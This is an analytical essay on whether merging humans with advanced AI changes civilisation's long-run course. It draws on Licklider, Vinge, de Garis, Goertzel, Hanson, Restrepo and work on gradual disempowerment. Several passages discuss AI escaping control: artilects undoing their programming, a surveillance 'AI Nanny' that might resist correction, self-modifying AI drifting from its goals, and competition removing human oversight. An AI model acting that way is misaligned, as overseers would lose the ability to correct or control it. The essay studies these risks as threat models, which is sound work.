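# Does It Matter in the Long Run Whether Humans Are Part of Advanced AI?

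## The question and its terms

Since the 1960s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about what place people will have once machines can outthink them. One hope is that humans will gradually merge with artificial intelligence (AI), first by working closely with it, then through implants that connect the brain to a computer, and perhaps finally by running human minds as software. The opposing view is that merging would matter a great deal to the people who did it but would hardly change the long-run future of civilisation, because the human contribution would shrink to almost nothing or someone would remove it.

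Both sides have in mind a future with superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Under his definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers, or even cultured brain tissue.

Suppose two civilisations both reach superintelligence. In the hybrid civilisation, scientists and officials have implants and think alongside AI partners, and each improvement in the machines goes into a system that still includes people. In the automated civilisation, people build AI systems that run the laboratories and design their own successors, and then step back. Humans start the process in both cases, but they stay part of it only in the hybrid civilisation, which takes the collaborative route to advanced AI. The automated civilisation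 takes the autonomous route.

After ten years, a visitor could easily tell the hybrid civilisation from the automated one. People in the hybrid civilisation would have had brain surgery, would still have work to do, and might wonder which of their thoughts were their own. People in the automated one might be rich and idle, or powerless over systems they no longer understand. After ten thousand years, it is much harder to say whether the two would still differ. The hybrid civilisation might have dropped its slow biological components within a century, so that the same sort of machine now runs both. The people in the hybrid system might instead have settled something in the first decade that nobody could later undo. Or the two civilisations might behave alike in every way an outsider could measure, and differ only in whether anyone in them has experiences.

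### Degrees of integration

Integration is how closely a human mind and an AI system work as one, and it comes in degrees. The loosest is the use of a tool. Erler and Müller (2025) give the example of a calculator in *AI as IA*, a survey of using AI to enhance people. The calculator produces the right answer to a hard multiplication without making its user better at mathematics. The user picks the problem and decides what to do with the result.

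A supervisor watches over a system that does most of the work. The psychologist and computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider described this arrangement in the large control systems of his day in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Their designers had tried and failed to make them fully automatic, so the operators mainly did the jobs that couldn't feasibly be automated. He suggested the unflattering name "humanly extended machines" for these systems.

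Licklider wanted the computer to be a teammate, and hoped that people would think with it as they do "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own". A simple case is a chess player and a chess program that choose their moves together, with the player weighing the program's suggestions against his own plan. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, proposed that tournaments admit such pairs. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of sixty years of work on human-AI collaboration, contrasts Licklider's colleague with the computer that Douglas Engelbart described in 1962, a tool for amplifying a person's intellect. Tong counts the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman as Engelbart's modern heir. Shneiderman wants designers to stop describing computers as teammates and build "supertools", which keep it clear who is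 responsible.

An implant goes further because it bypasses the eyes and fingers. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Some sit outside the skull, but those that need surgery give clearer readings. Erler and Müller describe trials in which people with paralysis control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs by thought. The person forms an intention, and an algorithm infers it from the brain signals. Devices that also stimulate the brain were still at the research stage when Erler and Müller wrote.

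The last degree is the upload, a working software copy of a particular human brain, also known as a whole brain emulation or "em". No one has made one of a human being. In a hypothetical case, a scientist's brain is scanned, and the copy continues her research on a server. At first the human mind does all the thinking. A commenter on the online essay *We have to Upgrade* points out that owners of enough hardware could speed up and copy such minds, and gradually enhance them into enormous superintelligences of human descent.

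The human part of a combined system is whatever human minds do in it, which can be large when the coupling is loose and tiny when it is tight. Someone using a pocket calculator does nearly all the thinking, while someone with an implant wired to a vastly faster AI might do almost none. Human control can also vary independently of both the coupling and the human contribution. Shneiderman, as Tong reports, puts human control and computer automation on separate scales and argues that a good design can score high on both. A modern digital camera does this by automating a huge amount while leaving the photographer in charge of the picture. It is harder to say whether that still works when the automated part is cleverer than the photographer.

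### Three senses of "matters"

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The route to advanced AI can have human consequences, which are its effects on whether the people involved survive, how well they live, how free they are and whether they remain the same persons. It can also affect the long-run trajectory, which is the broad course of civilisation over thousands of years or more, including who or what decides, what they value and what exists. Finally, it can affect the value of that trajectory, which is how good or bad it is that civilisation took that course.

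A person can consistently hold that the collaborative route is hugely important in one of these senses and nearly irrelevant in another, as in the sceptical view set out at the start. An implant that gives a paralysed woman back her speech changes her life but doesn't change the world of the year 12000. Two trajectories might differ in nearly everything and still be equally good. Two similar trajectories might also differ greatly in value. Bostrom's definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious. If the machines of the automated civilisation feel nothing and the minds of the hybrid one do, the two civilisations could make the same decisions for ten thousand years and many people would still say that one future was worth far more than the other.

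### Significance, persistence and contingency

Throughout *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill breaks long-run importance into three factors: significance, persistence and contingency. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) defines them exactly, for a feature of the world and an event that affects how long the feature lasts. Significance is the average value the feature adds per unit of time. Persistence is how long the feature lasts. Contingency is the share of that time in which the feature would not have existed without the event.

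Let V be the total value the feature contributes and T its duration, given the event, and let ΔV and ΔT be the changes the event makes compared with what would otherwise have happened. Then:

- Significance = ΔV / ΔT
- Persistence = T
- Contingency = ΔT / T

The product of significance, persistence and contingency is ΔV, the difference the event makes, because the other terms cancel. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with a feature whose value doubles each period, contributing 1, 2, 4 and 8 over four periods. The feature exists in all four periods with the event, but only in the second and third without it. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the 1 and the 8 that the event added. The product is 9, which is also the sum of the 1 and the 8.

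Familiar examples show how each factor can be low. The QWERTY keyboard has lasted well over a century, and its inventors could have arranged the letters differently, but the arrangement makes little difference to anyone's life in a given year, so its significance is low. A bad headache is significant while it lasts, but it is gone by the evening. Calculus is both significant and lasting, but Newton and Leibniz arrived at it independently, so the world would have had it without either one of them, and each man's discovery at most made it available sooner.

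Because the factors are multiplied, the result is small if any one of them is close to zero. To use invented numbers, if a feature is worth 10 units a year and lasts 10,000 years, and the event accounts for half of those years, the difference is 50,000 units. The difference would be only 5 units if the feature were worth a thousandth of a unit a year, if it lasted one year instead of 10,000, or if the event accounted for only six months of the 10,000 years.

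A factor close to zero can still matter if another is large enough. If the 10,000 years become a billion and the contingency stays at one part in 20,000, the difference rises back to 500,000 units. To argue that the collaborative route hardly matters in the long run, one therefore has to show that some factor is small compared with how large the others might be. Uncertainty makes this harder. MacAskill and colleagues warn that one cannot in general find the expected value by averaging each of the three factors separately and multiplying the averages. A small chance of lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilisation is very unlikely to change, may account for most of the expected value even if the effects of early choices will probably fade.

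Here the feature is that human minds have a real part in decisions, and the event is the choice of the collaborative route. If the hybrid civilisation stops including people within a century, persistence is low. If people stay but the decisions are no better for it, significance is low. If the automated civilisation would soon have brought people back into its decisions anyway, contingency is low.

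### From Licklider to Vinge

Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology. His example was a fig tree that only one species of insect can pollinate, and whose fruit feeds that insect's larvae, so neither can do without the other. He wanted computers and people to be coupled in a similar way. Part of his evidence was a record of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the record suggested a division of labour in which computers did the clerical work and people set the goals, framed the hypotheses and judged the results.

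Licklider did not expect the symbiosis to last. He wrote that it was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and conceded the distant future of thinking to machines alone. He did so partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, but he also took the possibility seriously in his timetable. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He thought the interim should be the most creative and exciting period in the intellectual history of mankind. The same idea still appears in the discussion of *We have to Upgrade*, which refers to "cyborg periods", when a human with an AI beats an AI alone in a given field, before AI alone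 pulls ahead.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Irving John Good (1966, usually dated 1965) explained why such an interim might be short. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument does not depend on the date. It depends on machines becoming better designers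 than people, after which it does not require human involvement.

Vinge took up Good's passage at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 and added the contrast that this report's question depends on. He listed several ways to reach greater-than-human intelligence: computers might "wake up" by themselves, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces might become so intimate that their users could fairly be called superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. He called the use of networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA), and thought it was very likely a much easier approach than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans.

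So far, that guess has held up poorly for implants. Erler and Müller describe brain-computer interfaces as primarily medical devices, with a few contested products for improving attention. The guess has held up better for the Internet, which Vinge also counted as IA.

He had hoped to find that IA was also safer, since it would let humans take part in what was coming, but he was sure only that it might offer more options. Amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and evolution has led people to treat competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might not do.

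Vinge's position on the long run is hard to classify. He held that superhuman intelligence will come if it is possible, because a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. In MacAskill's terms, the contingency of its arrival is then close to zero. But Vinge also wrote that "we are the initiators", free to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche with a small push, and admitted that it may be unclear which push is the right one. If he was right on both counts, people cannot choose whether the change comes, but they may still influence what form it takes.

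### The main views

The writers who have taken up the question since fall roughly into five camps.

- The machine side of any hybrid will grow so much faster than the human side that the human share becomes negligible even if nobody removes it, a thought that the AI researcher Hugo de Garis turned into a dilemma for would-be cyborgs.
- Competition will remove the human part, because firms and states that keep a slow component will lose to those that drop it, and *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, in Scientific American, accordingly foresees engineers building machines to outperform any opponent, "whether human or cyborg".
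- Merging with AI early and deeply enough will let people keep pace with it and so stay in control, as the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil have hoped.
- Humans and machines could come to depend on each other as completely as Licklider's fig tree and its insect, and last as a single unit.
- The choice of route matters mainly for the people who live through it, while the far future comes out much the same either way.

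## The argument that the human share becomes negligible

Hugo de Garis worked on building artificial brains while warning that their descendants, which he called artilects (short for "artificial intellects"), might exterminate humanity. *The Artilect War* (2001), a draft of his book on the subject, answers readers who thought he had overlooked cyborgs. They expected people to add machine parts to themselves gradually, so that humans and artilects would never face each other as separate species. De Garis gave three reasons for not treating cyborgs as a separate group. He wanted to keep his scenario simple, he expected opponents of artilects to hate advanced cyborgs just as much, and he thought the human part of an advanced cyborg would be too small to justify the distinction. An artilect the size of an asteroid would have about 10⁴⁰ components, while the brain has roughly 10¹⁰ neurons, so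 a person who turned into such a machine piece by piece would end up "negligibly different" from one that engineers had built from scratch.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015) argues in *Superintelligence*, an essay on Bostrom's book of that name, that any hybrid of human and nonhuman parts must eventually either hold back its nonhuman part, to keep some balance with the human one, or become essentially nonhuman. His reason is that human brains use very little of the computing power that their matter could in principle supply. An example of the second outcome is a cyborg whose robot brain does all but one quadrillionth of the thinking. He says the same of a "global brain", a worldwide network of people and AI programs that some researchers expect to become intelligent as a whole.

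De Garis accepted that the human and machine parts of a cyborg might contribute comparable amounts at first, while artilects were still small. He thought an upload, a computer running a scanned brain, would start out human in function and then also add so much capacity that its human component no longer counted.

### How large the machine part could become

In a 2008 paper with the same title as the book, *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimates how fast a brain processes information. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to about 10⁴ others, and each connection signals at most about 10 bits a second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁶ bits a second.

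De Garis bases his estimate for the machine on physical limits. A hand-held object contains about 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process 10³⁹ bits a second. De Garis gives roughly 10⁴⁰, ten times what these inputs give, but even the lower number is 10²³ times his figure for the brain. He estimates that an asteroid-sized machine would process 10⁵² bits a second. Such machines would need reversible computing, which avoids generating heat by preserving information instead of erasing it. He says conventional circuits on an atomic scale would get so hot that they would explode.

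Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, reports that de Garis has also made the point with a grain of sand, whose potential computing power exceeds that of the whole human race by many orders of magnitude. By de Garis's other figures, a grain with some 10¹⁹ atoms could process 10³⁴ bits a second, while eight billion human brains together process about 10²⁶.

He expected memory chips to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. But the memory chips on sale in 2020 still used far more than one atom per bit. He also thought that scientists might scan a brain into a computer for analysis by about 2021, and nobody has done that for a human brain. He suspected that it would take at least 50 years even to begin making real achievements in artificial brains. That now seems too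 slow as a guess about machine intelligence, though the machines have not come from copying brain circuits as he expected.

The dilemma doesn't depend on any of these dates, because a physical limit stays the same even if engineers approach it a century late. The dilemma could also hold if de Garis's limit is far too high. If heat, faults and wiring kept hand-held computers to a trillionth of that limit, they could still process 100 billion times as many bits as a brain.

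A bigger problem is that bits per second measure raw capacity, not thought. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, concedes that speed and size are prerequisites for intelligence but don't automatically produce it. A fast computer running a useless program contributes nothing to a hybrid's thinking. The dilemma therefore holds only if someone learns to turn most of this capacity into useful thought.

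### Fifty doublings

Ordinary exponential growth can shrink the human share of a hybrid to one quadrillionth fairly quickly. Suppose the human part stays the same size, while the machine part starts out equal to it and doubles repeatedly. After n doublings, the human share of the total is 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ).

| Doublings | Machine part, as a multiple of the human part | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | one half |
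| 1 | 2 | one third |
| 10 | 1,024 | about one thousandth |
| 20 | about 1 million | about one millionth |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | about one quadrillionth |

Fifty doublings take 50 to 100 years at a rate of one every year or two. De Garis's ceiling for a hand-held machine allows more than 70 doublings.

Slow growth in the human part only delays the point at which its share becomes negligible. If the human part doubled half as often as the machine, it would be about one part in 34 million by the machine's fiftieth doubling. To keep its share, it would have to grow as fast as the machine.

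De Garis points out that a biological brain has a fixed volume and thinks and learns slowly, so it can't grow along with the hardware. Uploads are a harder case for him, because copying them or speeding them up would make the human part grow too. He says the human component of an upload would shrink to nothing, but this assumes that everything added to it is nonhuman. Physics doesn't require that, although competition might favour cheaper and more efficient programs over human minds.

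Even if the human share shrinks as de Garis describes, it only follows that the human part hardly affects the long-run trajectory if influence is proportional to share, so that whoever does one quadrillionth of the thinking has about one quadrillionth of the influence. De Garis needed this premise less, because he was asking how cyborgs would look to Terrans, his name for people who oppose building artilects at all. A Terran might well see no point in distinguishing an advanced cyborg from a pure machine. But someone asking where civilisation will end up needs to know whether the tiny human part still directs the rest.

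### Share and influence

In *Causation as Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis (2000) discusses a case in which two people contribute equally but only one has any influence. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and their soldiers advance. The soldiers know they must obey the major, who is senior, if the orders conflict. They would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but would still have advanced if the sergeant alone had done so.

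Lewis had long held that a cause is something that makes a difference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* treats as the guiding idea of this approach. In the 2000 paper he allows the difference to be one of degree, in when and how something happens as well as whether it happens. Philosophers disagree about whether this account of causation is right, but it gives a workable measure of influence. In a hybrid, the human's influence is how far the system's acts would have changed if the human had wanted something else while the machine part stayed the same. A woman who wanted cities has great influence if she would have got forests had she wanted them instead, even if she does a quadrillionth of the thinking, but very little if she would have got the same cities with different front doors.

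By this measure almost everything has some influence. Lewis notes that the gravity of a distant planet very slightly changes the path of a thrown rock. He thinks people are right to neglect such differences, just as they can call a box empty when it holds a little dust. The human part of a vast hybrid might end up with as little influence as the planet or as much as the major, and we can't tell which from the size of its share.

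In a large firm, someone who does very little of the work can still have great influence over it. Suppose a woman owns a company with 100,000 full-time employees and gives it one hour a week. If each employee works forty hours, she does about one four-millionth of the company's work. Yet if she decides that the company should make hospital equipment instead of weapons, most of the staff may be doing different jobs within a few years. One of her accountants could come to the same view about weapons without changing what the company makes.

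So influence doesn't always follow share. But the owner's position also depends on things that a cyborg could lack. Her managers obey because she can dismiss them, and a court would back her if they refused. She can hire an auditor who understands the accounts as well as they do. A cyborg couldn't dismiss her machine part without giving up nearly all of her mind. A human court might be unable to follow what the machine part had done, and the only auditor able to check it would probably be another machine.

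A person can also express only so many wishes in a day. The machine part has to decide everything she leaves open, and that amount grows with each doubling. The company's managers fill in gaps too, but they are human and can guess fairly well what another human would have wanted. Even a perfectly obedient machine might leave its human partner in charge of a shrinking proportion of what it did. This would matter less for the long-run trajectory than the proportion suggests, provided that she still made the broad choices, because one decision between forests and cities can outweigh a trillion decisions about doors.

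The test can mislead if the machine part shapes what the human wants. She would appear to have a lot of influence, because different wishes would still lead to different acts, but her wishes would come from the machine. One would then have to ask what it would have taken for her to want something else.

I would therefore describe the effect of a shrinking human share differently from de Garis. It changes what human influence depends on. While the human and machine parts are roughly equal, the human can check the machine's work and refuse to cooperate. When her share is one quadrillionth, her influence depends almost entirely on the machine continuing to defer to her. De Garis doubted that it would, because sufficiently clever artilects could undo whatever their makers had programmed into them. Goertzel is less worried about machines built to keep their goals and forbidden to change themselves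 radically, but he tends to agree that an AI free to modify itself would probably drift away from its original goals. So on his view, lasting deference seems to require some limit on the machine part, which partly returns us to the first branch of the dilemma.

### Ants and bacteria

Goertzel grants that de Garis has a point, but replies that humans haven't made ants or bacteria obsolete, so superhuman machines need not make people obsolete. He adds that people might help shape the launch of superintelligence, which is a separate argument about early influence.

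The comparison with ants shows that a species can survive alongside a far more intelligent one, contrary to the assumption that inferior minds must disappear. Humans have no use for most ants and no wish to kill them all, and ants remain numerous. Goertzel's essay also describes the fear that a superintelligence would care no more about people than builders care about the ants under a construction site. Both comparisons can hold, since ants can thrive as a group even as builders keep destroying colonies.

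Surviving is also different from having influence. If all the ants in London wanted the city laid out differently, the planners would do nothing about it. Bacteria are a better example for Goertzel, because they change human behaviour a great deal. People build sewers, pasteurise milk and develop antibiotics because of them. But people do these things to protect themselves from bacteria or to make use of them, not to carry out their wishes. Humans might influence a superintelligence's acts in the same way, as a nuisance or a resource, but this is hardly the kind of influence that people who want to merge with AI are hoping for.

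The analogy is also weak because ants live outside human beings, while the question is whether a hybrid would keep one of its own parts. Mitochondria are a closer comparison. They descend from bacteria and now supply energy inside human cells, and they too have lasted without directing what people do.

### Holding the machine part back

The other branch of the dilemma keeps the human share from shrinking by limiting the machine. A cautious cyborg could preserve the balance in her own head by refusing upgrades, but other people could keep building machines without limit. On de Garis's figures, one hand-held computer at the physical limit would outperform all eight billion human brains combined by more than ten trillion to one. Giving every person a machine partner as powerful as their own brain would only double the human side's total. To preserve a balance across civilisation, someone would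 have to limit the machines of nearly everyone.

De Garis thought this very unlikely to work. It would require almost universal public opposition to artilects and a police state able to search the homes of suspected researchers, and it would have to overcome strong commercial and military interests. A few hundred determined experts in a remote colony might still defeat it. Goertzel likewise argues that stopping all advanced technology would require a global police state, which he thinks would be wrong and would probably fail anyway. He says even presidents and billionaires have less power over events than people imagine, citing Barack Obama's difficulties in closing the prison at Guantanamo Bay.

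People who favour limits can point to those that governments have agreed on for nuclear weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Goertzel regards nuclear weapons as the easier case because they need special materials and expensive machinery and have little immediate commercial use, yet controlling them still strains international politics. The usefulness of the comparison depends partly on how much hardware advanced AI needs, since inspectors can find a large factory more easily than a few programmers.

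Goertzel proposes an "AI Nanny", a machine that would restrain other machines. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would be instructed to prevent dangerous technologies and not to increase its own intelligence rapidly. Installing it would require the most powerful governments to cooperate more closely than they do now, or one group to act without asking the others. Goertzel admits that its makers might specify its goals badly and then find that it resisted correction. He would have it watch for its own misinterpretations, but doesn't claim that this solves the problem.

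The nanny would have to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. That is a long time for the people alive when it starts but a short delay on a scale of thousands of years, and fifty doublings could follow in the century after the handover. In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a nanny that would permanently prevent the Singularity, the upheaval he expects from superintelligence, although in the 2011 essay he had called a permanent or very long limit on new technology undesirable.

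Even while it lasted, the nanny would not keep human and machine intelligence in balance, because it would be much more intelligent than people. But it would preserve some human influence through the strong inhibition Goertzel wants it to have against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If the majority wanted something different, the nanny would act differently, however little of the thinking people did. People's influence would depend on the nanny keeping that inhibition, much as the cyborg's influence would depend on her machine part.

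## The argument that competition removes the human part

According to this argument, the human part of a hybrid is unlikely to survive competition, because rivals who drop it will overtake those who keep it. A cyborg who refused every upgrade could keep half of her thinking human for as long as she lived, but she would still need someone to employ, fund or obey her once other systems did the same work better.

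The economist Robin Hanson made the argument in *No Third AI Way*, a short post about the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, whose company Kernel was developing a brain chip. Many people fear that ordinary AI or ems will take all the jobs. They hope for a third way, in which people keep their jobs with the help of chips in or closely connected to their brains. Hanson thinks this is mostly a false hope.

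By Hanson's reasoning, an employer will hire people for a task if ordinary human brains are more productive at it than artificial hardware, whether or not those people have chips in their heads. If the hardware is more productive, a chip in the worker's head doesn't help her, because the chip does the work and the employer could run the same chip in a data centre without paying her. So people keep a place in the economy only if brains stay better at some important set of tasks. Hanson calls it "mostly irrelevant" whether the hardware is in a data centre or a person's head.

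Hanson doubts that brains will stay better at anything important. Factories can produce artificial hardware very quickly, and it could eventually run much faster than a brain on much less energy. People grow slowly, think at a limited speed, and are fragile and expensive, so they can win only where artificial hardware is very bad at the task. Hanson granted that it was that bad when he wrote, but it would not be with ems or other AI of similar general ability.

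He was right to say "mostly". An implant that passes a surgeon's judgement to the machine in a second instead of a minute makes the pair more productive, and may keep the pair competitive for longer, but only while her judgement still adds something. The argument also applies only to biological brains. Ems would have the same advantages in speed and copying as other software, and whether they would lose to AI built from scratch is a separate question.

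The sociologist James Hughes, whom Hanson quotes from their video discussion, thought instead that people were more likely to extend their brains with AI tools "slaved to the core personal identity of meat brains" than to happily accept software persons with rights of their own. He said people need AI inside their heads so that they aren't sidelined while virtual workers do all the work.

Hughes was predicting what people would accept, but Hanson's prediction was about what would be cheap, and a firm can put a program to work without recognising it as a person. Public reluctance would therefore protect human workers only if it became a law that held in every country that mattered. Hanson allows that, with strong enough global coordination, people could set aside "officially human jobs" and forbid machines from doing them, however much better the machines were.

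### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a machine works on a job for nine hours and a person then spends one hour checking the result. If engineers make the machine 100 times faster, its nine hours shrink to 0.09 hours and the job takes 1.09 hours. The person's check then takes up about 92 per cent of that time.

| Arrangement | Machine time | Human time | Total | Human share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
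| Original machine | 9 hours | 1 hour | 10 hours | 10% |
| 10 times faster | 54 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 5.4 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes | 92% |
| 1,000 times faster | 32 seconds | 1 hour | just over 1 hour | 99% |
| 100 times faster, and the machine also does the check | 6 minutes | none | 6 minutes | 0% |

A good checker could therefore charge a lot of money. Another hundredfold improvement in the machine would save only about five minutes, while a person who could do the check in half an hour would nearly halve the total time.

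It also gives the firm a strong reason to replace her. With the original machine, replacing her would have saved at most one hour in ten. Now it would cut the job from 65 minutes to six, so the firm could finish almost eleven jobs in the time a rival that kept its human worker took to finish one.

How much the delay from a human check matters depends on the job. An hour's delay could be fatal in air combat but would make no noticeable difference in designing a bridge that takes two years to build. A firm could also hire fifty checkers and run fifty jobs at once, which would restore its output even though each job took just as long. And if the check prevents a ruinous mistake once in a thousand jobs, it may be worth the delay every time. Experiments on human-AI teams can measure whether the check still prevents any such mistakes.

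The gap in speed could grow much larger. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At the lower figure, a machine would have the equivalent of 11 days to think for every second a person took, and the checker's hour would last more than a century for the machine. But these figures compare the speeds of components. An AI may need billions of operations to produce one thought, so a chip a million times faster than a neuron doesn't give it a mind a million times faster than a person's.

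### Restrepo's model of the whole economy

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has worked out what happens to wages and growth when machines can do every job. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that people know how to do all valuable work with some finite amount of computing power, or "compute". The amount of any task that gets done is

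X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour that goes into the task, Q is the compute that goes into it, and α is the compute it takes to replace one unit of labour. The model has two premises. The cost α is finite for every task, including physical and social ones, and the total supply of compute grows without limit.

Restrepo calls a task bottleneck work if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. A task is supplementary (or "accessory", in a July 2025 draft) if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. Supplementary work may include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges, and Restrepo suspects it includes the work of academic economists.

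He concludes that machines will eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, which economists often use to answer fears about automation. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him, because every hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend practicing law. Similarly, even if machines were better at everything, people might still do the tasks where their disadvantage was smallest.

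Restrepo accepts that people will have something to do, but he denies that they can remain the only ones doing bottleneck work. Suppose only people produced energy, while machines did everything else. The machines' output would grow with the supply of compute, faster than the energy supply. Extra energy would become more valuable until it was worth moving some compute into producing it. The lawyer never reaches that point because she can't copy herself. If she could do so cheaply, she would eventually have a copy do the typing.

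Once compute does all the bottleneck work, it also limits wages, since no employer will pay a worker more than it costs to replace her. Suppose the compute that could do a translator's work for a year would produce $30,000 worth of goods elsewhere. In the long run she can't earn more than $30,000 a year, however rich the economy becomes. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than it would cost to automate it, because otherwise someone would have done so.

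Labour's share of income tends to zero for the same reason. If C is the compute it would take to replace all human labour, and Q now stands for the economy's total compute, the share can be at most C / (Q + C). Q keeps growing while C stays fixed. Restrepo estimates the brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and says total compute could reach 10⁵⁴. With eight billion people, labour's share would then be below one part in 10²⁶. But he puts current capacity at 10²¹, so even on his lower estimate for the brain, compute would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match humanity's. By his figures, it has grown about a millionfold since 1980.

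Workers needn't get poorer as their share shrinks. Restrepo argues that total wages would be higher than in an economy without AI, because workers could always set up an AI-free zone and produce what they did before. This holds only if labour and compute are the sole scarce resources. If workers in the zone also needed land or copper, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that today's economy is already partly automated, and that workers might not gain from moving to full automation.

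The model includes workers like the checker in the ten-hour job. If the economy has plenty of compute but nobody yet knows how to automate a bottleneck task, the people who can do it earn a premium because they are scarce. When someone automates the last task their skill covers, the premium disappears and their wages drop to the cost of the compute that could replace them.

### Work that machines can't or shouldn't do

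Restrepo's result depends heavily on his premises. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if they fail for physical work, which is often much harder for machines than calculation. If machines can never do even one essential physical task, the economy still needs human labour, even with unlimited compute. If compute stops growing, the same is true when machines could do the task but it requires too much compute.

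Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute will keep growing as it has, and suggest that shortages of materials such as rare earths could also limit growth. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A delay of decades matters a great deal to workers but very little over thousands of years. A permanent limit on compute would be a better reason to think people will keep their role.

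*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) disputes the conclusion, arguing that the real bottleneck is human verification. Without enough of it, AI labour produces "counterfeit utility", output that appears useful but erodes the economy's capital. The paper says people "will indeed be missed" because someone has to set the aims, check the results and accept liability. This is plausible as long as machines can't reliably check one another. But checking is also work, so Restrepo's first premise covers it. The dispute is over whether any amount of compute could replace a human checker, and neither model can settle that by itself.

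People may not want AI to replace humans at some tasks. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, since human struggle is much of what makes sport worth watching. Restrepo argues that in such cases enough compute can make up for the missing "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that is never tired and always available, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it wasn't human. This is more convincing for medicine, where people mainly want to get well, than for sport, where they want to watch humans compete.

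Restrepo himself thinks much of today's work may never be automated, because the economy will have more important uses for its compute. Thompson and colleagues grant that growth could continue even if machines don't do every human task. A preference for work done by humans could therefore preserve millions of jobs without keeping people in any role that growth depends on.

Supplementary work can still carry influence, even if it earns a tiny share of income and involves a tiny share of the thinking. A judge, for example, may add nothing to growth and yet decide what a whole industry is allowed to do.

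### Institutions that no longer need people

That sort of influence may depend on people being useful. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't run without people, so even leaders who don't care about people have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

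A government, for instance, needs productive citizens to tax, soldiers who will follow orders and officials to run its departments. If it treats them badly enough, it may lose its revenue or face a coup. A government that got its revenue, army and administration from AI systems could ignore its citizens with much less risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on the public. Norway doesn't fit the comparison well, because it was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But its government still needs human police and officials, so we can't infer from it how a state that needed nobody would behave.

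Competition can remove humans from their role even if no AI system seeks power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and states that rely on people for defence or economic planning fall behind their rivals. Attempts to fix one problem can make another worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

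Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in decisions. They compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

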